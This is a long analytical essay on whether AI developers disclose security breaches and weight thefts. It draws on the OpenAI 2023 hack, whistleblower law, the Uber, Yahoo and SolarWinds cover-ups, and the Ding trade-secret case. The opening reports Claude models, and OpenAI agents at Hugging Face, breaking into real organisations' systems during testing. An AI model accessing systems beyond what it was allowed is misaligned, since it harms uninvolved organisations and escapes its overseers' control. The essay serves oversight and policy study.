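A company that looks harder for intrusions finds more of them and so has more to report. For example, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic went through more than 141,000 runs of its own cybersecurity tests after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. It dates the earliest to April, three months before the review began on July 23, 2026.

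The test machines should not have had internet access. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, its testing partner, knew that they did until additional monitoring revealed it, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that two of the three hacked organisations hadn't noticed the activity either. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, in test sessions that its first review had missed, according to The National CIO Review's *Anthropic Finds Another Claude Hacking Incident*.

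None of these incidents was a theft of weights. But the evidence had been in stored logs for months, and a company that had deleted its logs or never searched them would have had nothing to disclose, so its public record would have looked better than Anthropic's.

The same could happen with stolen weights. Suppose gangs steal the weights of both Halden and a competitor. Halden has paid for good monitoring, so it finds the theft and reports it to the AI Office, which starts asking questions. The competitor keeps its logs for 30 days and never looks at them, so it misses the theft and advertises a year without incidents. An executive who foresees this might put off buying better monitoring, or decide after a minor alarm that nobody needs to search the old logs.

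This incentive not to look is limited, because companies have their own reasons to catch thieves. An intruder who still has access can do further damage, and companies have caught some employees copying confidential files. The incentive is probably strongest when the theft is long over, because the company can't get the copy back and a search may bring it little except trouble.

Record-keeping duties could offset much of the incentive. A law could require frontier developers to log every access to their weights and every large transfer out of their networks, keep the logs for two years and show them to an inspector on request. A company that kept no logs would then be breaking the law even if nothing had been stolen. Two years of logs would cover even an intrusion as long as the average BRICKSTORM one. Mandiant already advises companies to keep logs well beyond 90 days and to send them immediately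 to a central store, because some intruders wipe the logs on the machines they break into.

Good logs can also keep a company from reporting too much. Mandiant warns that a company that can't prove how far an intrusion went may have to assume the worst and disclose that. If the gang had also broken into Halden's customer database, for example, complete logs might show that it opened 200 accounts, not 20 million. This gives companies a reason to keep logs where they already have to report breaches, as they do for personal data. The reason is weaker for weights in California, where Halden usually wouldn't have to report anyway.

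A rule requiring companies to keep logs would also have to require them to search the logs, or let auditors do so. Even a careful search might not expose Halden's engineer, because the log would show an authorised employee opening files that the job required.

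## OpenAI's 2023 intrusion and how it became public

OpenAI found out about an intrusion in 2023 and told its own staff, but the public learned of it from a newspaper about 15 months later. No law seems to have required the company to tell anyone else. Most laws that have taken effect since then would not require such disclosure either.

### The break-in and the decision to keep it private

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told employees about the breach at an all-hands meeting in San Francisco that April and informed the board. They did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

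The *New York Times* broke the story on July 4, 2024, relying on two people who spoke anonymously. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's reprint, *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), cites them as saying that the executives decided against an announcement because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. The executives also saw no danger to national security, since they took the hacker for a private person and knew of no links to any foreign state.

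OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said the company had addressed the incident and shared it with the board. According to a photo caption in The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), which reprints an earlier version of the article, the breach did not reveal the code behind OpenAI's systems.

With so little on the record, even basic facts became muddled. Wodecki (2024), in *OpenAI Failed to Report 2023 Hack, No Customer Data Taken*, dates the break-in to April and says the board chose to keep it quiet. In the *Times* account, the staff meeting was in April, and the executives decided to keep the break-in quiet.

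The executives had a reasonable case for treating the theft as minor. In June 2024, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told the *Times* that even the theft of Anthropic's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful to society, and OpenAI's forum in early 2023 concerned older, weaker models. But some employees took the breach more seriously because they feared that China or another adversary could steal the company's technology in the same way.

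### Which security claims the case tests

The intrusion is fairly strong evidence that OpenAI guarded its research discussions poorly in early 2023. If the executives were right about the hacker, someone without a government's resources got in and took design details. The hacker's apparent lack of government backing reassured the executives, but it would be the most damaging fact about OpenAI's security, since a foreign intelligence service could presumably have got at least as far. However, a lone hacker can be very skilled, and OpenAI has not explained how it worked out who was responsible without help from law enforcement.

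Research secrets matter even when the model weights are safe. A competitor that learns a better training method can use it to build its own model, and OpenAI cannot take the knowledge back.

The case is much weaker evidence about the security of the model weights. Nobody has said whether the hacker tried to reach them. A sustained but failed attack on the servers that held them would count in OpenAI's favour, but if the hacker only wanted to read the forum, the break-in did not test those servers' defences. The break-in also does not contradict OpenAI's present claims about encryption and multi-person approval, which date from 2026 and concern unreleased weights.

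Matt Knight, then OpenAI's head of security, told the *Times* that the company had started investing in security "years before ChatGPT". That could be true whether or not the investment kept hackers out. The intrusion came only months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the investment evidently had not secured the forum by then.

OpenAI has not published how the hacker got in, which an outsider would need to know to judge the company more precisely. It also has not published the exact date, how long the hacker had access, how the company discovered the break-in or which discussions the hacker read. It has not said what it fixed afterwards, so the case gives little indication of whether the same attack would work today.

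OpenAI was more forthcoming about an attack that failed. In October 2024, it announced that a suspected China-based group called SweetSpecter had emailed malware to its staff (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI said its existing security controls had stopped the emails from reaching employees' corporate accounts. Two cases don't establish a policy, and OpenAI may have become more open after the *Times* story. But a company that discloses only the attacks it stops will look safer than it is, even if every statement it makes is true.

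### Would OpenAI have to report it today?

As far as anyone knows, the hacker in 2023 took none of the personal data listed in state breach laws, so those laws did not apply. The GDPR would have applied only if the stolen discussions contained personal data it protects, and nobody has suggested that they did. The SEC's four-day rule for listed companies did not exist until later that year, and it would not have covered OpenAI, which was private.

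If the same thing happened now, the newer laws would apply as follows:

- **The state AI laws:** OpenAI would not have to report the theft in California, or in New York and Illinois once their laws take effect, because the hacker took no weights and nobody was hurt.
- **The EU AI Act:** The theft probably caused none of the harms that make an incident serious.
- **The EU's Code of Practice:** OpenAI could argue that the five-day deadline does not cover a forum break-in that involved no model.
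- **NIS2:** OpenAI would probably have to warn a European cybersecurity authority if it counts as a cloud provider.
- **CIRCIA:** OpenAI might have to tell CISA once the final rule takes effect.
- **Form 8-K:** OpenAI would have to tell the public only if it were listed and judged the theft material.

In the United States, OpenAI could probably make the same choice again. It might have to report such an intrusion to a European authority, but that report would normally stay confidential, so the public would still depend on someone inside the company to disclose it.

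### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI technical program manager who worked on preventing serious harm from future AI, sent the board a memo. He argued that the company was not doing enough to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets.

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in the spring of 2024. He told the *Times* that the company had accused him of leaking other information and that the dismissal was politically motivated. Bourgeois said OpenAI appreciated the concerns he had raised and that they "did not lead to his separation". She also disputed his description of the company's security, including the 2023 incident, which she said OpenAI had dealt with before he joined.

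Her last point seems to conflict with the *Times* account of a memo that followed the breach. Both could be true if Aschenbrenner heard about the incident after joining and wrote the memo then. The two sides might also have meant different incidents.

Accounts of the alleged leak also differ. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI had dismissed Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, but that it was unclear what they had leaked. Morris (2024) describes an alleged leak to journalists in *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases*. Wodecki says that Aschenbrenner reportedly shared internal documents with outside researchers to get feedback. Woo and Palazzolo also call Aschenbrenner an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had joined a failed attempt to remove OpenAI's chief executive,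 Sam Altman. This connection makes a political motive for the dismissal conceivable but is not evidence of one.

An informed employee's warning to the board is useful evidence about a company's security claims, because the employee has seen the defences and has less reason than the company to overstate their strength. But outsiders have only a one-sentence summary of Aschenbrenner's memo, so they can't tell whether he had found specific weaknesses or was making a general argument about China.

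### What California's whistleblower law protects

Aschenbrenner probably had no legal protection when he wrote the memo. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report a violation of the law to the government or to someone with authority inside the company, but weak security around research secrets probably broke no law.

SB 53 has given employees more protection since January 2026. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the general whistleblower law now protects any employee who reasonably believes that a developer has violated SB 53 and reports it to the authorities. At Halden, for example, a colleague of the engineer who copied the weights for foreign spies could safely tell the attorney general that Halden had broken its published two-person rule, even though Halden does not have to report the theft.

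If Halden had promised nothing so specific, the colleague would find it harder to qualify for protection. SB 53 also protects warnings about "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk, but only when they come from employees whose work concerns critical safety incidents. A security engineer might qualify, though no court has settled how broad that category is. The danger must also count as catastrophic under SB 53. The colleague's case would be stronger if the stolen model could give expert advice on biological weapons. A cyberattack that the spies directed themselves would not count, however large.

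Aschenbrenner's job might well have met the test, and a board is a plausible recipient for such a warning, but the memo's subject would be a problem. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not protect employees for warning that a critical safety incident might happen, even inside the company. A memo about how easily spies could steal research secrets is even further from what the law covers.

SB 53 gives warnings a more formal route to the board. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel, update the employee who made the report every month, and inform the board of disclosures every quarter. LawAI thinks companies could probably work out who had used the channel, and the law does not explicitly forbid them from trying. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for companies of this size. A lawsuit could cost more, because a dismissed employee can seek damages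 and a court order.

None of this would have protected the two people who told the *Times* about the 2023 intrusion. California's law does not explicitly protect disclosures to the public, even in an emergency. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock, a policy director at LawAI, says existing law does not cover disclosures to the press or to private organisations. He thinks sharing information with outside safety groups probably should not be protected. One argument for that view is security, since an employee who sends out a description of a company's defences creates another copy for thieves to find. But the state can keep what it receives confidential, so protecting only reports to the authorities does little to inform the public.

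### The October 2026 dismissals

Whether employees may talk to outside safety groups became a public dispute in October 2026. On October 1, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident.

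OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) quotes the company's statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It did not publish the details. Nolan relays a *Bloomberg* report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which would give the company an ordinary security reason to care where the information went.

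Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They say they never knowingly dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Korbak said OpenAI had blamed how he communicated with METR but had given no examples and put nothing in writing. The letter says OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation and that he tried to follow them as they were at the time. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on keeping it possible to monitor AI models. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and kept his managers informed.

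OpenAI gave Wang a different reason, her access to an executive's email. The letter says that the company had given her this access for recruiting and that its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

These accounts conflict, and outsiders cannot resolve them without seeing the messages and the policies. On October 29, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked OpenAI for some of the missing facts, including what the three had shared and with whom. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, writes that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt was then a researcher at Redwood Research, which had examined the Hugging Face incident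 alongside METR. Disappearing messages make it harder for a company to establish what an employee disclosed, but people also use them for ordinary privacy.

Korbak and colleagues fear that the dismissals will make remaining employees afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. OpenAI replied in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." Even if that is true, an employee who does not know which rule the three broke may decide it is safer to say nothing.

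The House letter also describes how two employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly for the models to ship on time. OpenAI did not mention the warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Congress in August, and the lawmakers instead cited the *New York Times* as their source for them.

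## What happened to companies and executives that hid breaches

OpenAI's executives apparently broke no law by keeping the 2023 break-in private. American authorities have punished other companies and at least one executive for hiding breaches, though mostly for misleading investigators or investors rather than for silence alone. The penalties were often small compared with what a company could hope to save by keeping quiet.

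### Uber's payment to its hackers

Joseph Sullivan, who ran security at the ride-hailing company Uber, was probably the first security executive to face criminal charges for mishandling a breach, according to Axios' *Ex-Uber security chief gets probation for concealing 2016 data breach* (2023). In an earlier breach, in 2014, a hacker found a login key for Uber's cloud storage in code on the public site GitHub and used it to download data on tens of thousands of drivers. The FTC then opened an investigation into Uber's security and what the company had said about it. Sullivan worked closely on Uber's response. He gave FTC staff a presentation, testified about encryption and supervised at least two of the company's official statements, according to the appeals court's opinion, *USA v. Sullivan* (McKeown, 2025).

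Hackers contacted Uber's chief security officer ten days after he testified under oath in November 2016 and told him they had broken in, according to Help Net Security's *Former Uber CSO avoids prison for concealing data breach*. They had entered Uber's private GitHub account, found the same kind of key and taken data on 57 million users and drivers, including about 600,000 unencrypted driver's licence numbers.

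Nobody at Uber told the FTC about the breach, although the agency was already investigating the company over nearly the same failure. Sullivan and colleagues tracked down the hackers, paid them $100,000 and had them sign a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement described the break-in as research under Uber's bug-bounty programme and omitted that the hackers had downloaded data. Sullivan told Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, that the hackers had signed, but did not tell the general counsel. Sullivan also approved new statements to the FTC that the stored data was encrypted.

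The breach stayed secret for about a year and came out because Uber changed its chief executive. Sullivan told the new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, about the hack but falsely said that the hackers had downloaded nothing. When Khosrowshahi discovered the truth, he fired Sullivan and announced the breach. According to prosecutors, both hackers had attacked other technology companies while the breach was still secret.

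In October 2022, a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC and of misprision, the crime of concealing a known felony. Fortune (2022) reported that he faced up to eight years in prison. Prosecutors asked for 15 months, according to KTVU's *Former Uber exec sentenced for covering up data breach* (2023). Judge William Orrick gave him three years' probation, 200 hours of community service and a $50,000 fine, but warned that the next executive in a similar case should expect prison. The appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025, and the U.S. Supreme Court refused his petition on June 29, 2026, ending his appeal (*Order List*, 2026).

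Uber itself paid far more, agreeing in 2018 to a $148 million settlement with the attorneys general of all 50 states and the District of Columbia, or about $2.60 for each person whose data the hackers took. British and Dutch regulators fined it another £385,000 and €600,000. The FTC replaced its earlier Uber settlement with a stricter one. In 2022, federal prosecutors agreed not to charge the company, which promised to help with the case against Sullivan and admitted that its staff had hidden the breach from the FTC. The states relied largely on laws that protect personal data such as driver's licence numbers, so a company that hid a theft of model weights alone would not face the same claim.

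### Why silence alone was not the crime

The obstruction statute that prosecutors used against Sullivan requires proof that a federal agency had a proceeding pending, that the defendant knew about it, and that the defendant corruptly tried to influence or impede it. The charge would have failed if the FTC had not been investigating Uber in 2016.

Sullivan argued that he personally had no duty to tell the FTC anything, and that the jury should have been told that withholding information is a crime only for someone with such a duty. The judges did not decide whether he was right about the law. Uber admitted it had a duty to disclose the breach to the FTC, and the judges were sure any jury that convicted Sullivan must also have found that he made Uber break that duty. The case leaves open whether an executive can obstruct an agency just by withholding something that neither the executive nor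 the company had to disclose.

He also complained that the judge had not told the jury to look for a connection, or "nexus", between his conduct and the FTC's investigation. The Justice Department accepted that the law requires one but denied that his case raised the issue, according to MLex's *US DOJ opposes high court review of Uber security officer's conviction* (2026). The Supreme Court gave no reasons for refusing to hear his case, so its refusal doesn't settle the question for other defendants.

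Misprision requires a completed felony, a defendant who knows of it, and a failure to report it, but it does not require a pending investigation. The statute also requires that the defendant "conceals" the felony, which courts have generally taken to mean an active step, such as lying to the police or hiding evidence. McKeown paraphrases the statute more loosely, as concealing a felony or failing to report it, but the difference did not matter in Sullivan's case because he had helped draft an agreement that misdescribed the crime.

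He argued that the agreement had made the hackers' access lawful after the fact. The judges disagreed, saying that a hacker must have permission at the time of access. If companies could grant it afterwards, they said, hackers could download sensitive data and then demand both a ransom and immunity. The judges did not decide whether a genuine bug-bounty programme can authorise access in advance. Cathedral said it was working under such a programme when it entered Anthropic's systems.

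OpenAI's executives did not tell the FBI about the 2023 break-in, but nobody has reported that they falsified a document or paid the hacker, so it is hard to see a case for misprision.

### Yahoo's two years of silence

Yahoo hid a larger breach for longer, and no executive went on trial. By December 2014, its security team had concluded that hackers associated with Russia had stolen personal data on at least 108 million users and probably the entire user database. The team called this data the company's "crown jewels", the term RAND uses for model weights. The chief information security officer told senior managers and lawyers within days, according to the SEC order in Altaba's *Form 8-K* (2018). (Altaba is what remained of Yahoo after it sold its main business.) The managers and lawyers did not consult Yahoo's auditors or outside counsel. Yahoo notified 26 users whose email accounts the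 hackers had opened, out of the hundreds of millions affected.

For almost two years, Yahoo's reports to investors described data breaches as something that might happen. In 2016 it negotiated the sale of its main business to the telecoms company Verizon. When Verizon asked about past breaches, Yahoo sent a spreadsheet listing four minor ones. Yahoo then signed a contract stating that it knew of no breach serious enough to harm the business, although its new security chief had recently told at least one senior manager that hackers had probably stolen the whole database.

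Yahoo announced the breach on September 22, 2016. The SEC's (2018) press release on the later penalty says that investors waited more than two years, but the dates in its order show a wait of 21 months. Yahoo's shares fell 3% the day after the announcement, erasing nearly $1.3 billion of market value, and Verizon later cut its purchase price for Yahoo by $350 million. By then Yahoo had also disclosed a separate breach from 2013, so the discount probably reflected both.

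The SEC fined Yahoo $35 million, a tenth of the discount. Yahoo neither admitted nor denied the findings. The SEC accused it of negligence, which is easier to prove than intent to deceive, and based the case on what Yahoo had told investors while it knew about the theft. The agency also faulted Yahoo for having no procedure for the security team to report breaches to the people who wrote its public reports.

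That failure could easily happen at an AI developer. Suppose Halden's security team discovers the gang's theft and tells one busy lawyer, who does nothing. The people writing Halden's risk report might then repeat in good faith that criminal groups cannot steal its weights.

### Companies that played down the SolarWinds attack

In 2020, hackers working for Russian intelligence hid malware in an update to Orion, a network-management program made by SolarWinds. Thousands of organisations installed it, and the hackers chose some of them for further attacks. Four companies that the attackers had reached agreed in October 2024 to pay the SEC nearly $7 million in total. The blogger Dissent (2024), in *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures*, reprints the agency's announcement:

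| Company | What it told investors | What the SEC said it knew | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unisys | Cyberattacks were a hypothetical risk | Hackers had broken in twice and taken gigabytes of data | $4 million |
| Avaya | Hackers had read a "limited number" of emails | They had also opened at least 145 files in its cloud storage | $1 million |
| Check Point | Only generic descriptions of intrusions and their risks | Hackers had entered its systems | $995,000 |
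| Mimecast | An account of the attack that omitted what kind of code was stolen | The nature of the code, and how many encrypted credentials the hackers had accessed | $990,000 |

The companies settled without admitting or denying the findings. Mimecast's case most resembles a theft of model weights, because part of what it played down was the loss of its own technology. As with Avaya, the SEC charged it over how it described an incident it had announced. Two of the SEC's five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented, partly because they thought the missing details would not have mattered to investors.

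A company might conclude from these cases that it should describe an intrusion fully. It might also conclude that saying nothing is safer when no rule requires an announcement.

### The suit against SolarWinds and its security chief

In October 2023, the SEC also sued SolarWinds itself and Timothy Brown, its head of information security, accusing them of fraud both before and after the attack. In July 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case, including all the claims about what SolarWinds said after it discovered the attack. According to the National Law Review's summary of the ruling, those claims failed because they relied on "hindsight and speculation". The judge was not willing to punish SolarWinds because an early account, given when it knew little, later looked incomplete.

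The only SEC claims against SolarWinds that the court did not dismiss concerned a "Security Statement" on the company's website, according to Prager and Sarlitto (2024), *Court Dismisses Most of SEC's Claims Against SolarWinds*. The statement described the company's security practices in some detail, including its access controls and passwords, and the SEC alleged that employees knew the descriptions were false. SolarWinds had written the statement for customers and posted it before listing its shares, but the claims could still proceed because investors could read it after the listing, according to the law firm Fenwick's *SEC v. SolarWinds*.

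Anthropic is in a similar position because it published detailed security claims before its own listing, and investors can still read them. The ruling also gives companies a reason to be vague. The judge dismissed the legal claims based on general assurances in press releases and blog posts because he thought no investor would rely on such assurances. On that reasoning, Anthropic's list of ten controls exposes it to more legal risk than a sentence about taking security seriously would, although the list is much more useful to outsiders.

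No court decided whether the Security Statement was fraudulent. The two sides told the judge in July 2025 that they had a settlement in principle. On November 20 they instead agreed to dismiss the case permanently, without stating why in the agreement, according to McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025). In *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the SEC says that it dismissed the case at its own discretion and that the decision does not necessarily reflect its position in other cases. The SEC could try the same argument again under different leadership, and shareholders can already use it in private suits. But a security chief deciding today whether to correct a false statement knows that the SEC dropped its best-known case about such a statement.

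### Counting the attacks that companies hide

The breaches that Uber and Yahoo hid became public, so their cases can't show how often companies hide breaches successfully. Researchers have tried to estimate this indirectly.

Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, compared attacks that listed American companies disclosed themselves with attacks that the companies withheld until outsiders discovered them. Share prices fell by about 0.7% after the disclosed attacks and by about 3.6% in the month when the withheld ones were discovered. The study concludes that managers tend to disclose milder attacks and withhold more severe ones. The larger fall could also be because investors were punishing the concealment as well as the attack.

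The study also estimated, from the falls in share prices, that managers disclosed an attack once investors put the chance of one at about 40%. This is a threshold for disclosure, not the share of attacks that companies hide. Investors who hear nothing can't tell whether a company is safe or hiding an attack, so they pay a little less for its shares. If disclosure would cut the price by 3% and suspicion has already cut it by 1%, the manager does better by keeping quiet, but the benefit of silence shrinks as suspicion grows. The estimate suggests that a company could keep quiet about a theft of model weights for a long time, because investors rarely have any reason to suspect one.

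Reporting laws may not stop companies from hiding breaches. *The Unintended Cost of Data Breach Notification Laws* (Obaydin, Xu and Zurbruegg, 2024) used the different dates on which American states adopted such laws to study their effects, and found signs that managers held back more bad news afterwards. The evidence is indirect because the paper measured the risk of sudden share-price crashes, which can happen when a company's hidden bad news comes out all at once. That news can also concern matters other than breaches.

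The most direct count of unreported attacks comes from the attackers' own records. From July 2022, the FBI had secret access to the servers of Hive, a ransomware gang, and could see whom it had attacked. In January 2023, the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, said that only about 20% of Hive's victims had reported the attack to law enforcement. Many of the others may have had no duty to report, and some were outside the United States.

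In a 2023 survey by the security company Bitdefender, 42% of IT and security professionals said they had been told to keep a breach confidential when they knew they should report it, and 30% said they had done so. In its 2025 survey, 58% said they had been told to do this. These figures are a rough guide at best, because Bitdefender sells security products and the respondents decided for themselves what they should have reported.

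Statisticians can sometimes estimate a hidden total from two incomplete lists. Suppose the police know of 100 attacks, insurers know of 80, and 20 attacks are on both lists. The police have heard of a quarter of the insurers' cases. If they hear of a quarter of all cases, the total is about 400, and 240 attacks are on neither list. But this works only if being on one list doesn't make an attack more likely to be on the other. A company that hides an attack from the police will usually hide it from everyone, which makes the estimate too low.

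None of these methods would work well for stolen weights. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, so an anonymous survey would do little to hide the identities of their security staff, and the FBI is unlikely to get a foreign intelligence service's list of victims.

### Whether silence pays

Compared with disclosing a breach, hiding it saves a company an amount *G* if it stays hidden and costs an extra penalty *F* if it comes out. If the chance that it comes out is *p*, hiding the breach saves money on average when (1 − *p*) × *G* is greater than *p* × *F*, or equivalently when *p* is less than *G* / (*G* + *F*).

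If *G* is the $350 million discount and *F* is the SEC's $35 million penalty, hiding the breach would have been profitable for Yahoo unless the chance of exposure was above 91%. The SEC's penalty alone would therefore have deterred only a company that was almost certain someone would find out. Yahoo also paid $80 million to settle with shareholders who said it had misled them about its breaches, and adding that to *F* lowers the threshold to about 75%. The real threshold was probably lower still, since Verizon could have sued if it had discovered the breach after the sale.

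If disclosing the gang's theft would cost Halden €100 million through lost contracts and a lower share price, the company would expect to gain from hiding it unless the chance of exposure was above 99%. That assumes a fine of about €1 million, roughly the most that SB 53 allows. With the €600 million fine that the EU could impose, Halden would expect to gain only if the chance was below about 14%. Both percentages assume that silence would be illegal, which it usually wouldn't be in California.

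A developer that is about to sell shares could save much more by hiding a theft. If news of a theft had cut the price in Anthropic's $81.3 billion offering by 1%, the company would have received $813 million less, about 23 times what Yahoo paid the SEC. Hiding a theft then would be unusually risky, however, because buyers can sue over omissions.

The money that a cover-up saves goes mostly to the company, but the person who has to sign the false statement risks prosecution. Sullivan lost his job and has two felony convictions. A security chief who remembers this may refuse to take part or insist on telling the lawyers, so his case may well deter concealment more than any fine on the company. It does less to deter chief executives, since prosecutors never charged Kalanick.

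### What could reach an AI company that hid a theft of weights

If Halden simply keeps quiet about the gang, most of the theories used in these cases fail. It has not obstructed an investigation, because no agency is investigating it. Breaking in to copy the weights was a felony, but Halden has taken no active step to conceal it. If Halden is privately owned and tells its investors nothing about break-ins either way, they would have trouble showing that it misled them.

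A cover-up would change this. If Halden paid the gang to sign a false account of the theft, the executives who arranged it could face a misprision charge much like Sullivan's. Deleting the access logs to hide the crime would probably also count as concealment, but losing them under a routine 90-day retention policy would not.

Halden has also announced that criminal groups cannot steal its weights. If it leaves the announcement on its website after learning about the gang, investors could bring the kind of claim that survived in the SolarWinds case. That claim would depend heavily on when the security team told the executives.

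The FTC could act against the same announcement without proving intent. It has to show that a claim or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. Halden could argue that people choose a chatbot for its answers and don't care who else has a copy of the model. That argument is weaker for business customers, who might worry that a thief could study the weights to find ways to attack their products built on the model.

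The FTC is already investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. In October 2026, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency had confirmed the subpoenas, which were part of an inquiry it began that summer into possible consumer protection violations. The FTC reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

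These demands could make hiding a breach much riskier for the two companies. An executive at either one who discovered a theft of weights and withheld it to mislead the FTC would be in roughly the same position as Sullivan when the hackers wrote to him. The company has to disclose the theft to the agency if the demands cover every security incident, even though SB 53 does not require a report. If they cover only harm to users, its lawyers could argue that the theft is outside their scope.

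What the companies give the FTC will normally stay confidential unless the agency brings a case. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can place the company under a 20-year order and seek more than $50,000 for each violation. Uber's revised order required the company to report certain later breaches of consumer data to the FTC or face such penalties. In a settlement with an AI developer, the FTC could ask for a similar promise to report stolen weights, even if nobody had yet been hurt.

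## What criminal cases and lawsuits over stolen AI secrets reveal

The public has learned more about how an AI company's security works in practice from court cases than from any incident report. The most detailed case is *United States v. Linwei Ding*, in which a jury convicted a Google engineer of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputers. Google's security staff testified about their controls and why these failed to catch him. Neither Ding's case nor the later ones involving xAI and OpenAI are publicly known to have involved a frontier model's weights, so they mostly show how companies guard their other secrets.

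### What Ding took

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software that helps AI chips run efficiently in its data centres. He had permission to read confidential documents about the data centres' hardware and software. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began uploading confidential material to a personal account on May 21, 2022, and continued at intervals until May 2, 2023. In June 2022, a Chinese startup called Rongshu offered to make him its chief technology officer. Ding did not tell Google about the offer or about Zhisuan, a company he had founded by May 2023 to build software that coordinates large numbers of AI chips.

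The known size of the theft grew as the case went on. The Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) counted more than 500 confidential files and brought four charges. Eleven months later, the new indictment counted more than 1,000 files and brought 14. After the trial, Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reported the government's total as 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. A single report from Google in early 2024 might have given less than half the final number of documents.

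Prosecutors sorted the stolen secrets into seven categories, which cover the design of Google's AI chips, the machines and network hardware built around them, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. The stolen documents could help a competitor build the kind of computer that trains a model like Google's Gemini, but nobody could use them to run Gemini.

### The controls Google had

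The superseding indictment says that Google took "reasonable measures" to protect its secrets, including guards, cameras and badge readers. It says Google also required two-factor authentication, logged what employees did on its network, and used software and human analysts to look for suspicious patterns in the logs.

The trial in January 2026 gave a less flattering picture of Google's security. The Wire China reported the testimony of Google's security staff in detail, and Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) described the defence's arguments about who could read the documents.

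| What the indictment said about Google's controls | What else came out |
|---|---|
| Only employees whose work related to the secrets could open them | The defence said that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents |
| A monitoring system logged certain transfers out of the network | It did not flag the uploads of 2022 and 2023 |
| The security team received an alert if someone's badge and login were in different places | Google did not notice when an intern swiped Ding's badge in California while his laptop was in China |
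| Google automatically limited network access for employees travelling to China | Ding uploaded 66 files from Google's network while he was there |

Matt Linton, a member of Google's security team, testified that the way Ding copied files had removed identifying information that the monitoring software relied on. The volume of data also hid the theft. Google's software for tracking uploads and downloads recorded about six million events a day. At that rate, it would have recorded about two billion during the year in which Ding was copying, and his documents would have made up fewer than one in a million of them if each counted as one event. But he uploaded 129 files on the first day alone, which a search for unusual bursts of activity might have caught.

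Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Intelligence Agency official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, called Google's work on insider threats "horrific". Ding was a difficult case in one respect, because his job gave him a reason to read the documents. Google's failure to catch the misuse of his badge is harder to excuse, because the company had a control for exactly that situation, and the government cited that control as an example of the company's care.

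### How Google found out

Google first caught Ding over a much smaller theft. In early December 2023, its security team noticed the 66 files he had uploaded from China. Some contained information about Google's employees, so the team suspected he was planning to leave and recruit his colleagues. On December 8, an investigator, Bradley Fuller, questioned him by video at 9 a.m. California time, which was 1 a.m. where Ding was. Fuller noticed that the room was very dark and thought Ding was not in the office.

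Ding denied having another job. He signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential material in his possession, and Fuller closed the case. Fuller did not know about the 14,000 pages in Ding's other account, although Google still had logs of the uploads.

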